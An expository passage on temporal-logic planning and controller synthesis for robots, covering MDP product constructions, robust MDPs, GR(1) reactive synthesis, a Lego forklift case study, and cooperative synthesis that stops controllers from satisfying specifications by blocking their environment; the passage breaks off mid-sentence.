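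Consider a patrol with the formula GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, which tells the robot to keep visiting both rooms and never enter c. A corridor connects the rooms. Each attempt to enter one succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in the corridor. The automaton's states are *seek a*, *seek b*, *round complete* and *failed*, with J empty and K = {*round complete*}. These four product states form an accepting end component:

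| Product state | Allowed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (corridor, seek a) | go to a | (a, seek b) with 0.9, no change with 0.1 |
| (a, seek b) | return | (corridor, seek b) |
| (corridor, seek b) | go to b | (b, round complete) with 0.9, no change with 0.1 |
| (b, round complete) | return | (corridor, seek a) |

A robot that follows the table completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1, even though some of its attempts fail. Suppose there is a shortcut from a to b on which the robot slips into c 5 per cent of the time. The shortcut is not allowed, because it can lead out of the set. A robot that used it on every round would have a 0.6 per cent chance of staying out of c for 100 rounds.

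The program needs to consider only end components. FOND planners have to assume fairness, but in an MDP a run is fair with probability 1, so an action taken infinitely often in a state produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. The states and actions that recur forever therefore form an end component, which is accepting if the run satisfies the formula. So the maximum probability of satisfying the formula equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

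### The task with a, b and c

In the one-off task, the robot's first move takes it to a with probability 0.9 and to c with probability 0.1. A short passage from a leads to b with probability 0.8 and to c with probability 0.2. A long passage from a leads to b with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to a. Once the robot reaches b, it can stay there forever, so (b, *both done*) with the action "stay" is an accepting end component.

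Let x be the highest probability of success from a. It satisfies

x = max(0.8, 0.5 + 0.5x).

Value iteration solves this equation by starting with x = 0 and repeatedly putting the latest value into the right-hand side. The first round gives max(0.8, 0.5) = 0.8, the second gives max(0.8, 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.9, the third gives 0.95, and the values tend to 1. The long passage is therefore the right choice, and the probability for the whole task is 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 for the short passage.

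Each early round gives the best chance of success from a within that many moves, rather than with no limit on moves. With one move left, the short passage is better. With two left, the robot should try the long passage and, if that fails, take the short one, which gives a 0.9 probability of success. Discounting can also favour the short passage. If reaching b earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.7, the short passage is worth 0.56 and the long one about 0.54.

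Ding and colleagues calculate the values with a linear program, which minimises their sum while keeping each at least as high as the expected value of every available action. However the values are calculated, the program must choose, among the actions with the best value, one that makes progress towards the goal. For example, if the robot may also wait at a, waiting leaves its probability of success at 1, so it appears as good as taking the long passage, but a robot that always waits never reaches b.

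### Why the product removes the need for memory

On patrol, as on the errand, the robot's position alone doesn't determine which way it should leave the corridor. In the product, (corridor, *seek a*) and (corridor, *seek b*) are different states, each with one fixed action.

A fixed action for each product state is enough because the chance of reaching an accepting component depends only on the present product state and what happens next, so an action that is best on one visit is best on every visit. Inside the component, Ding and colleagues have the robot take the allowed actions in turn, which requires a counter. The counter is unnecessary if each state has one action that brings the robot closer to a chosen state in K, as in the patrol table. To use the policy, engineers run the automaton alongside the robot, and the automaton's current state is all the memory the policy needs.

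The running time depends mostly on the size of the product. Finding the end components takes time at most quadratic in that size, and solving the linear program takes polynomial time. The automaton can be very large in theory, but Ding and colleagues point out that many formulas produce much smaller automata, and that a program can delete transitions for combinations of labels that never occur in the building.

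The best-known tool is PRISM, a model checker by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker, which can maximise the probability of an LTL formula and produce the policy. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) lists PRISM and MRMC as tools for both verification and policy synthesis on finite models.

### Predictions and a real robot

Ding and colleagues illustrated their method with a simulated surveillance robot. The robot collects a task at one place, observes an event at one of two others, and returns for the next task. At one of the two observation places, it sees the event on 80 per cent of its visits. The MDP had 15 states and the automaton 52, so the product had 780. The program found a policy that succeeds with probability 1 in about seven seconds. But they had chosen the robot's movement probabilities arbitrarily, so the example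 does not test how well such predictions hold in a real building.

In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) compared predictions with the behaviour of a real robot. The robot was a small wheeled platform with a laser range finder, which drove through corridors and intersections made of foam walls. It used radio tags on the floor to identify its current region. It had four controllers, for following the road, turning left, turning right and going straight. Because a turn's success depends on the direction the robot arrives from, each state of the MDP recorded the previous region as well as the current one.

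Lahijanian and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by running 500 simulations for every controller in every state, using a simulator that reproduced the robot's measured delays and sensor noise. They then measured four randomly chosen sets of probabilities on the real robot and found no significant difference from the simulated ones.

They wrote the tasks in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which a formula can itself set limits on probabilities. For example, one task told the robot to keep to regions from which its chance of next entering a merely "relatively safe" region was below 0.5. PCTL formulas are cheaper to solve than LTL formulas, but for some nested ones the algorithm can miss a solution or return a policy that is not the best. The results for four tasks were:

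| Task | Predicted | 500 simulations | 35 robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach destination 1 through safe regions, or relatively safe ones with medical supplies | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Reach destination 1 through safe or relatively safe regions | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Reach destination 1 with the limit of 0.5 described above, avoiding unsafe regions | 0.152 | 0.118 | not run |
| Reach destination 1 and then destination 2, with restrictions on each leg | 0.259 | 0.244 | not run |

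The agreement on the real robot is good, but 35 runs are a weak test. The 0.229 represents 8 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.12 and 0.39. The 500 simulations are more precise, but they used the simulator that supplied the probabilities, so they mainly test whether the MDP's states recorded enough of the past. Lahijanian and colleagues think the remaining differences arose because the states recorded slightly too little of it. Both tasks on the real robot had the form "stay in permitted regions until you reach the destination". Such a task needs no memory of what the robot has already done, so the runs did not test the product with an automaton.

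The first row also shows that even the best policy may perform poorly, since it failed there more than three times in four. A better result would have required more reliable controllers or a less restrictive task. Computing a policy took less than 0.06 seconds even for the most demanding tasks, whereas building the model by simulation took about 8 hours.

### Policies that are equally likely to succeed

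Many policies can satisfy a formula with the same maximum probability. A robot on patrol satisfies GF a ∧ GF b whether it completes a round every minute or every month. In *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding and Smith therefore search among the maximum-probability policies for one with the lowest average cost between visits to a chosen kind of state, such as a place where the robot uploads data.

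In one example, a robot picked up items and delivered them to one of two depots. The automaton had 101 states and the product had 37,269, and the calculation took about 20 minutes. In a simpler example, the predicted cost between observed events was 15.737, and the average over ten simulated runs was 15.86. Those runs used the same model as the prediction, so they test the calculation but not the model's accuracy.

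Minimising average cost can also favour policies that keep postponing a required visit. Suppose b is the upload point and a is far away. If the robot visits a at ever longer intervals, it still visits a infinitely often, but its average cost approaches that of never going there. Ding and Smith's algorithm does not always find the minimum-cost policy, but they prove that it does for tasks that require the robot to visit a list of places in a fixed order on every round, so that no visit can be postponed. In *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013) called the existing solutions to the cost problem sub-optimal and gave an optimal one.

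### Service robots

Service robots mostly perform tasks that end, so Bruno Lacerda, David Parker and Nick Hawes used co-safe LTL, the part of LTL in which some finite prefix of the trace is enough to establish that a formula is true. An ordinary finite automaton can represent these formulas, and the program only has to maximise the probability of reaching its accepting state. In *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2014), they extended PRISM to do this, deployed it on a mobile robot and let users add tasks while the robot was working.

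*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that took its probabilities from the robot's own experience. As the robot moved, it recorded whether it got from one point on its map to the next and how long it took. The system used these records to predict success rates and travel times for each time of day.

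In a simulated example, the robot had to check three rooms without entering a spot where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. The direct route carried a 20 per cent risk of ending up on the forbidden spot, so the policy took a detour. Its predicted probability of success was 0.729, the chance that all three doors are open.

If one door is shut, the full task is impossible, so every action has a success probability of 0. A policy that only maximises this probability then gives the robot no reason to check the other rooms. Lacerda and colleagues solved this by ranking three aims in order of priority: the probability of finishing, progress through the automaton, and expected time. When their robot finds a door shut, it goes on to the nearest room it has not yet checked.

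The system ran on robots for more than eight months in total, at sites that included offices and a care home in Vienna. At an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, a robot carried objects between people across more than 2,000 square metres. The product for this task had 16,672 states, and building the model, solving it and preparing the policy took under seven seconds in total. These deployments show that the method is practical on a working robot, but not that its probabilities were accurate, because Lacerda and colleagues report no observed success rate to compare with a predicted one.

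### When the probabilities are wrong

How much a modelling error matters depends on the task. In the errand with a, b and c, suppose each attempt at the long passage ends in c with probability ε, but the model omits this. The robot then reaches b from a with probability 0.5/(0.5 + ε). With ε = 0.01 this is 0.98, slightly below the model's prediction of 1, but the policy does not change because the long passage remains the better choice until ε reaches 0.125.

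In the patrol example, a small error in the transition probabilities can change the answer from 1 to 0. If every attempt to enter room a has a one in a thousand chance of ending in c, the four states no longer form an end component. The robot will eventually enter c, so every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, even though the robot still has about a 90 per cent chance of making 100 such attempts without entering c. The program therefore cannot distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. End components depend on which probabilities are exactly zero, and no finite number of trials can establish that a probability is zero.

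One response is to give the program a range for each probability and ask for the best guarantee. Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, maximise the lowest probability of success that any values in a given uncertainty set could produce. They form the product as before and convert it into a form that dynamic programming can solve. The value of a product state s then satisfies

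x(s) = max over actions u of [min over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s′) · x(s′)].

The robot chooses the action with the highest probability of success under the worst-case transition probabilities. Suppose the short passage leads to b with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and otherwise to c. The long one leads to b with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, to c with a probability of at most 0.1, and otherwise back to a. In the worst case, the short passage succeeds with probability 0.7. If the robot takes the long passage every time it is at a, its worst-case probability of success x satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8, so it should still take the long passage.

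If the limit for c is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the worst case for the long passage falls to about 0.67, and the robust policy switches to the short one. That is a mistake if the long passage never actually leads to c, because the robot gives up certain success for a chance of at most 0.9. Wider ranges make such mistakes more common, but the guarantee fails if the ranges are too narrow to include the true values. Even with ranges, the worst-case probability of patrolling forever is 0 if every attempt to enter a might carry a small risk of c, so somebody still has to decide which accidents are impossible.

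Ranges are also useful when the probabilities are exact but the model is coarse. A robot moves through continuous space, but PRISM needs a finite list of states. If one state stands for a whole region, an action's chance of success may depend on where in the region the robot is. *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (Luna, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2015) therefore reduces continuous motion to an MDP with a range for each probability, forms its product with the task's automaton, and computes a policy on that product.

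Research on such models continued in 2025 and 2026. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) deals with actions for which the engineer knows the probability of reaching some set of states but not how that probability is divided within the set. For instance, she may know that the robot slips on one attempt in ten but not how often it slides left rather than right. To save computation, the method replaces Rabin automata with limit-deterministic ones, which become deterministic after a certain point in the run.

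*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) seeks controllers that give a continuous system a near-optimal probability of satisfying an LTLf formula within T steps, with tight bounds on that probability. A time limit also removes the sudden drop in the patrol example. If the robot must complete only ten rounds, a one in a thousand risk on each attempt lowers its chance of success by about 1 per cent.

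These methods still require someone to supply the ranges. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) kept the product with a Rabin automaton but used learning to find the policy.

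## Robot controllers synthesised from temporal logic

A robot searching a building for a missing person cannot fix its route in advance, because its next move depends on what its sensors detect. Often nobody knows the probability of finding the person in a given room, so an engineer cannot model the search as an MDP. The engineer can still write down assumptions about what the sensors may report and synthesise a controller that works in every case those assumptions allow. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, developed this into a complete method that takes a floor plan and a formula and produces motor commands.

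In their early work, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) divided the floor into cells, used a model checker to find a sequence of cells that satisfies a temporal formula, and turned the sequence into a continuous path. One way to find such a sequence is to have the model checker test the claim that none satisfies the formula, since any counterexample is a sequence that does. Marius Kloetzer and Calin Belta automated a similar method for linear systems. Such a robot can visit rooms in a complicated order and needs sensors only to locate itself, but it does not react to what happens around it.

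### The GR(1) form

The 2009 method also divides the floor into convex polygonal cells. Each cell has a proposition that is true when the robot is in that cell, so exactly one of these is true at a time. Anything the robot can switch on and off, such as a camera, also has a proposition. The robot controls all of these propositions, and the environment controls the sensor propositions.

The specification has the form φᵉ → φˢ, where φᵉ contains the assumptions about the environment and φˢ the guarantees. Each side has three parts, joined by "and":

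| Part | Assumptions φᵉ | Guarantees φˢ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Possible sensor readings at the start | Where the robot starts and what is switched on |
| Step-by-step rules, G(…) | Possible next readings, given the present state | Permitted next cells and actions, given the present state and the next readings |
| "Infinitely often" conditions, GF(…) | What the environment keeps doing | What the robot must keep achieving |

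The last row gives the fragment its name, Generalised Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). With m assumptions and n goals of this kind, the robot has to satisfy

(GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

GR(1) cannot express FG p, but it can express any goal that has a deterministic Büchi automaton, if the user adds propositions for the automaton's states. For the errand with a, b and c, the user would write rules that update the propositions *nothing done*, *a seen* and *both done* at each step, and then require G ¬c and GF *both done*.

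### A search with one sensor

In one of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' examples, a robot looks for Nemo in four of a building's 12 regions. When it senses him, it stays where it is and turns on its camera. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search.

A smaller version needs only two rooms, a and b, with a corridor k between them. Let s mean that the sensor detects Nemo. The assumptions are that s is false at the start and that its value cannot change while the robot is in the corridor:

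¬s ∧ G(k → (X s ↔ s)).

Nothing here assumes that Nemo is in the building at all. The robot starts in the corridor with its camera off. Its step-by-step rules say which cells are next to each other and that it can be in only one at a time. They also say that if the next reading of s is true, the robot stays in its present cell with the camera on, and if the reading is false, the camera is off. The goals are

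GF(a ∨ s) ∧ GF(b ∨ s),

so the robot must keep visiting both rooms unless it keeps finding Nemo. One strategy has six states:

| Present state | If s is false next | If s is true next |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, a is next | Enter a | Cannot occur |
| In a, camera off | Corridor, b is next | Stay, camera on |
| In a, camera on | Corridor, b is next | Stay, camera on |
| Corridor, b is next | Enter b | Cannot occur |
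| In b, camera off | Corridor, a is next | Stay, camera on |
| In b, camera on | Corridor, a is next | Stay, camera on |

If the robot senses Nemo infinitely often, both goals hold. Otherwise, after the last time it senses him, it alternates between the rooms forever.

### Solving the game

Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published the algorithm that finds such strategies in 2006. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller account. At each step of the game, the environment chooses sensor readings that its rules allow, and the robot then chooses its next cell and actions. The algorithm's basic operation takes a set of states and finds every state from which the robot can enter that set in one step, whatever the next readings are. The algorithm repeats this operation in three nested loops, each of which runs until its set stops changing.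 Such a stable set is called a fixed point.

The middle loop works backwards from one goal. For a ∨ s, it starts with the states in which the robot is in a or s is true. It then adds the corridor, from which the robot can always enter a. Next it adds room b, because there the robot either senses Nemo or can leave for the corridor.

The outer loop ensures that the robot can still reach the next goal after reaching one. It starts by treating every state as winning. It then removes the states from which the robot cannot reach each goal and still be in a winning state afterwards, and repeats this with the smaller set. In the search for Nemo, it removes no states.

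The inner loop deals with assumptions. Suppose other people open and shut the door to b, and the engineer assumes GF *open*. A robot outside the shut door cannot get in on its own. The inner loop finds the states in which the robot can wait while the door is shut and make progress once it opens. If the door stays shut forever, the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to reach b.

If the game has N states, the algorithm needs at most on the order of m · n · N² basic operations. A simpler implementation needs N³. N can be exponential in the number of propositions, but ten propositions give at most 1,024 states, so N² is at most about a million. GR(1) avoids the doubly exponential growth of full LTL synthesis because the user in effect writes the deterministic automata by hand.

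Bloem and colleagues' game is slightly stricter than the implication φᵉ → φˢ, because the robot has to follow its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own. The plain implication would let the robot break one of these rules now if the environment was going to break one later.

### Driving from cell to cell

The strategy specifies a move from the corridor to a, but the motors need a speed and direction at every moment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a separate continuous controller for each move between neighbouring cells, based on a method by Conner, Rizzi and Choset. This method maps the cell onto a disc, solves Laplace's equation there to obtain a smooth surface that slopes towards the correct exit, and maps the surface back onto the cell. A robot that follows the slope from any point in the cell crosses into the chosen neighbour without entering any other cell,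 so it can make every move in the finite strategy.

The proof assumes a robot that can immediately move in any direction. A car cannot do this, so it needs different controllers. The synthesis does not change if those controllers have the same property.

The robot reads its sensors throughout each move. If it senses Nemo while it is still moving towards the corridor, it stops and turns on the camera. In *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007), an earlier version of the method, the robot read its sensors only when it entered a new cell. The 2009 version still has some delay, because the camera may stay on after Nemo disappears until the robot reaches the corridor.

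### What "correct by construction" covers

Kress-Gazit and colleagues call their controllers correct by construction, meaning that if the environment satisfies φᵉ, the robot's path and actions satisfy φˢ from every permitted starting point and for every permitted sequence of sensor readings. This guarantee is much stronger than passing a set of tests, but it depends on several conditions.

Sensors must be accurate, because the formula refers to s, not to Nemo. If a broken sensor never detects anything, the robot can drive past him forever and still satisfy the formula. The robot must also know which cell it is in, and its continuous controllers must suit its real dynamics. Above all, the assumptions must be true. If the sensor detects Nemo in the corridor, the strategy has no next state and the program stops with an error. The same is likely to happen if somebody carries the robot to another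 room. GR(1) can react only to "known" unknowns (*Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception*, 2022).

As with the bus arbiter, the formula may still not express what the user wanted. But synthesis does catch conflicting rules, because it produces no controller for them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points under ten rules. One rule required the robot to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding any dog it sensed, unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. The rules conflicted if a dog and a cat appeared at once, so the program found no controller until the researchers added an exception. A programmer writing the same behaviour by hand might not have noticed the conflict until the robot encountered both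 animals.

### Unrealisable specifications and counterstrategies

A specification may be unrealisable because its rules contradict each other or because the robot has to reach a room that has no entrance. In other cases the environment can prevent success, for example by keeping the door shut to a room the robot must keep visiting. This is a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to satisfy every assumption and still force the robot to break a guarantee.

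Counterstrategies can help engineers find missing assumptions. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute a counterstrategy and then generate assumptions that would rule it out. They add one of these and, if the specification is still unrealisable, repeat the process. In their example, a controller receives a request r and a clear signal c, and sets a grant g and a valid signal v. It must satisfy

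G((c ∨ g) → X ¬g) ∧ G(c → ¬v) ∧ GF(g ∧ v),

and it must eventually grant every request. The environment can win by keeping r and c on forever, since v must then stay off. Assuming GF ¬r rules out this counterstrategy but not another that keeps c on while r changes. Two of the repairs the program finds imply G ¬c, which makes the specification realisable by assuming that nobody ever uses the clear signal. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be what the designer intended.

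Later methods look for less restrictive repairs. Alur and colleagues ask the user to choose which variables the new assumptions may mention. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) avoids this choice by deriving the assumptions from the logical conflict between the counterstrategy and the guarantees it violates. For the request example, this method adds GF ¬c and then G(¬v → X ¬c). *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) points out that the second assumption is enough on its own, and gives an algorithm that removes redundant assumptions like the first.

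All these methods search for an assumption under which a controller exists, but that assumption may be false. "The door is always open" and "the door is open infinitely often" both repair the robot's specification. The second is safer because it requires less of the environment, but neither helps if the door is permanently locked.

### More cells and shorter horizons

The animal-herding robot worked in 35 regions, with three on/off sensors and three actions it could switch on or off. This gives at most 35 · 2³ · 2³ = 2,240 combinations. Adding one sensor doubles that number, as does adding 35 regions. Adding regions also adds goals, because the robot has to search every region and each search is a separate goal. Doubling the number of regions therefore multiplies N² by four and the number of goals by about two, so the bound on the work grows about eightfold. In 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues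 could produce an automaton with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer.

The number of states grows much faster if something can change in every cell. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) considers a vehicle on a road three cells wide and L cells long. If L is 20 and each of the 60 cells may or may not contain an obstacle, there are 60 · 2^60 states, or about 7 × 10^19. Considering only the next three columns reduces this to 9 · 2^9 = 4,608 states.

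*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2009) used a receding horizon to divide a large synthesis problem into smaller ones. The vehicle computes a strategy for a short distance, follows the first part of it, and then computes another from its new position. Control engineers had long used this method to optimise the motion of continuous systems.

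A vehicle that plans only three columns ahead could enter a lane that is blocked in the fourth, with no room to turn round. To prevent this, the engineer needs a condition that each short strategy preserves and that ensures the next one exists. The method therefore applies only to systems whose structure allows such a condition. One is easier to find on a road, where progress always means moving forward, than in a building, where the robot may have to go back for something.

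### The Lego forklift

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) investigated what an engineer would find difficult about the method. Their robot had two distance sensors, a sensor for detecting stations, and an emergency button. It had to keep delivering cargo between stations without running into anything. One version of the controller waited two seconds after each command so that the motors could finish. The other ran continuously, with a cycle of about 50 milliseconds.

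The two specifications used 23 and 26 Boolean variables, more than half of them auxiliary. Synthesis took only about two seconds for each on a laptop and produced controllers with 3,412 and 2,888 states.

Writing assumptions that were true of a real room was much harder. Maoz and Ringert first assumed that whenever the robot turned, its distance sensor would be clear at the next step. The synthesised controller looked right on inspection, but the robot turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. They then assumed only that turning would *eventually* clear the sensor, so the robot turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away, which the assumption guaranteed. The final version assumes that backing or turning eventually clears both distance sensors unless the robot goes forward or stops, so the robot can no longer turn once and then wait. In another early version, the forklift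 sometimes stopped on a station forever, because this made one of the assumptions fail.

False sensor readings caused trouble in the continuous version. Once, the robot detected a station that was not there and stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading was correct, which violated the assumption that this sensor's value stays the same while the robot stands still, and the robot never moved again. Another time, a distance reading kept crossing the obstacle threshold. This violated the assumption that the robot would meet at most two obstacles between stations, and from then on it drove forward without stopping for anything. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expected a controller to halt in most cases when its assumptions failed, but the forklift example shows that it may instead carry on with no guarantee, which is more dangerous.

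The first variant of Maoz and Ringert's specification went through seven versions, and new features made it unrealisable in many cases, though they do not report how often it was wrong. One counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The program their tool generated for exploring it was too large to compile, so they worked through a text printout by hand. They found that the environment could confirm the same lifting action twice in a row, which made the controller record the cargo as loaded and then immediately as unloaded. They fixed this by adding one condition to one assumption.

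### Tools and language models

Several tools now handle different parts of this work. LTLMoP, from Kress-Gazit's group, takes a map and a mission in restricted English and produces a controller for a simulated or real robot. TuLiP, from Murray's group at Caltech, is for systems with continuous dynamics, and *Cautious Planning with Incremental Symbolic Perception* used it for driving manoeuvres. Slugs is a GR(1) solver that researchers can extend with their own variants of the game. Spectra, from Maoz and Ringert's project, combines a specification language with a synthesiser and tools for finding mistakes.

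Recent research has concentrated on the specification, which also gave Maoz and Ringert the most trouble. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) aims to derive it from examples of behaviour. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair a robot's controller after the environment has violated an assumption. It also notes that a program can write part of a specification automatically, such as the rules about which places are connected, so that the user only has to describe the task. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs's overview of the field, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), lists the accuracy of the model, the amount of computation and the kind of guarantee synthesis can give among the main difficulties in using it on real robots.

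Language models can also translate the task into temporal logic. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) turns instructions in ordinary language into LTL with a statistical guarantee of correctness. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) turns an English description into a temporal formula and then into a finished design, though for circuits rather than robots. It checks each circuit against both the model's formula and a correct one written by a person. If the translation is wrong, a circuit can pass the first check and fail the second. Users who have only the English description cannot run the second check, so they have to read the formula and decide whether it matches what they meant.

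## Controllers that succeed by making their environment assumptions fail

The forklift that stopped on a station forever satisfied its specification. Maoz and Ringert assumed that the station sensor's reading stays the same while the forklift stands still, and that driving forward eventually takes it off the station. If the forklift drove forward for one step and was still on the station, it could stop permanently. The reading then never changed, so the second assumption was false and the specification no longer required any deliveries.

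Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, reproduce the problem in a maze small enough to work through by hand.

### Two robots in a maze

The maze has six cells. The synthesised controller moves one robot, and the environment moves another, which Majumdar and colleagues call the obstacle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | Free | Obstacle's goal |
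| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and starting place | Free | Robot's goal and starting place |

Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle cells. At each step, the obstacle moves at most one cell, then the robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

The robot has to keep visiting its two goals. It cannot do this against every obstacle, because an obstacle that parks in a middle cell closes the passage forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting its own two goals, which means it has to clear the passage again and again. Let r be the robot's position and o the obstacle's, and let UL, UR, LL and LR be the corners. Apart from the rules of movement, the specification is

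(GF o=LL ∧ GF o=UR) → (GF r=UL ∧ GF r=LR).

Conditions of the form GF are called liveness conditions, since they require something to keep happening.

In a sensible strategy, the robot lets the obstacle go first. The robot waits in LR until the obstacle has reached the upper row, moves to the lower middle cell, and waits again until the obstacle is in UR. The robot then moves up and then left to UL. The return journey is the same with the rows swapped.

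Slugs, the GR(1) solver, returned a different strategy. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot goes to the lower middle cell and stays there, trapping the obstacle in its corner. If the obstacle moves immediately, the robot waits until the obstacle reaches the upper row, then crosses to LL and stays there, so the obstacle can never return to LL.

Either way, the robot never reaches UL. The specification still holds, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Here the left side is false because the obstacle can no longer visit both its goals infinitely often.

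The slightly stricter game that GR(1) solvers use does not help here, because a parked robot breaks no step-by-step rule. It also does not break GF r=UL at any particular moment, since it could still go to UL later.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show the difference with a client that sends requests. They assume that the client sends requests infinitely often and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system must grant each request at the next step, withholding a grant breaks a step-by-step rule, which the stricter game forbids. If the system only has to grant each request eventually, it can withhold the first grant forever. The client then has to stay silent, which makes the assumption of infinitely many requests false.

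### Why an implication rewards blocking

Bloem and colleagues compare such a system to a coach who promises the owners a win if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

They then rank the four possible outcomes in several ways. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
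|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking the obstacle produces the outcome in the last row, which ranks as high as complete success under the plain implication but below every other outcome under the cooperative ranking.

A solver for the plain implication may therefore return either kind of strategy, and the usual GR(1) algorithm has features that favour blocking. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem identify two in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (2015). First, the algorithm gives priority to the winning moves it finds earliest. It counts a position where the environment has no legal move as a win and finds it in the first round, perhaps before it finds the moves that lead to a goal. Second, the inner loop, which collects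 states where the robot can wait for an assumption to come true, does not distinguish waiting for a door to open from preventing it from opening.

Bloem and colleagues argue that a system should be correct, do as well as it can after an assumption has failed, keep trying when it cannot guarantee success, and let the environment fulfil the assumptions where possible. They compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four aims.

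### Leaving the environment a chance

In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a robot has to patrol two rooms joined by a door. Its engineer assumes that the door is open infinitely often and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. The robot can stand there forever once the door is closed. Under the second assumption the door then stays shut, so the first assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol.

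The engineer could add an exception that allows the door to stay shut while the robot is in the way. But a large specification may need many such exceptions, and finding them all by hand would defeat the purpose of synthesis. Dropping the assumption about the door doesn't work either, because no controller exists without it.

Ehlers and colleagues instead require the controller to be *cooperative*: it must satisfy the specification and also ensure that, at every point in every run, some continuation satisfies all the assumptions. The guarantees hold in that continuation too, because the specification requires them whenever the assumptions hold.

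Their algorithm deletes every robot move that would leave the environment without a legal move. It also requires that every winning position have a path to each of the environment's goals, and that any wait can end in progress. The finished strategy adds the environment's goals to the cycle of goals the robot pursues. The robot heads for each of these added goals in turn, and moves on if the environment's choices prevent it from getting closer.

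The extra computation was small on a grid of 15 by 8 cells, where ordinary synthesis took 0.8 seconds and cooperative synthesis took 1.3. In a maze of 32 by 32 cells with a door, which gives about two million positions, ordinary synthesis took 28 seconds and 205 MB of memory, while cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds and 590 MB. A cooperative controller may also fail to exist where an ordinary one does, for example if nothing can stop the environment from trapping itself. Ehlers and colleagues suggest using an ordinary strategy in that case and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a position that allows it. They also have a method for the whole of LTL with several levels of cooperation, but it takes doubly exponential time.

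Chatterjee, Horn and Löding took a different approach in 2010 with obliging games, in which the system also has to leave the environment a chance to succeed. But as Majumdar and colleagues describe these games, the system has to win whether or not the environment fulfils its assumptions. The robot in the maze can't guarantee that, because an obstacle parked in the passage makes its task impossible.

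Assume-admissible synthesis, by Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, assumes that the environment pursues its own goals sensibly. It rules out *dominated* strategies, those that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats. An obstacle that parks in the passage forever never reaches its own goals, so its strategy is dominated and the robot does not have to prepare for it. The method has to solve a separate synthesis problem for each player. Majumdar and colleagues also consider its assumption stronger than their own, which is only that the obstacle will reach its goals if nothing prevents it.

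The most cooperative solution would be to synthesise controllers for the robot and the obstacle together. Bloem and colleagues object that the robot's guarantee would then hold only with that particular obstacle controller. The robot's strategy might no longer work with another controller, even one that also kept the obstacle visiting both corners.

### What a single trace cannot show

Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy *non-conflicting* if, after any finite beginning of a play, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. This is essentially the condition that Ehlers and colleagues had set. Let L(f) be the set of infinite plays that are possible when the robot follows strategy f, and let A be the set of plays in which the liveness assumptions hold. If pfx(S) is the set of all finite beginnings of plays in S, the condition is

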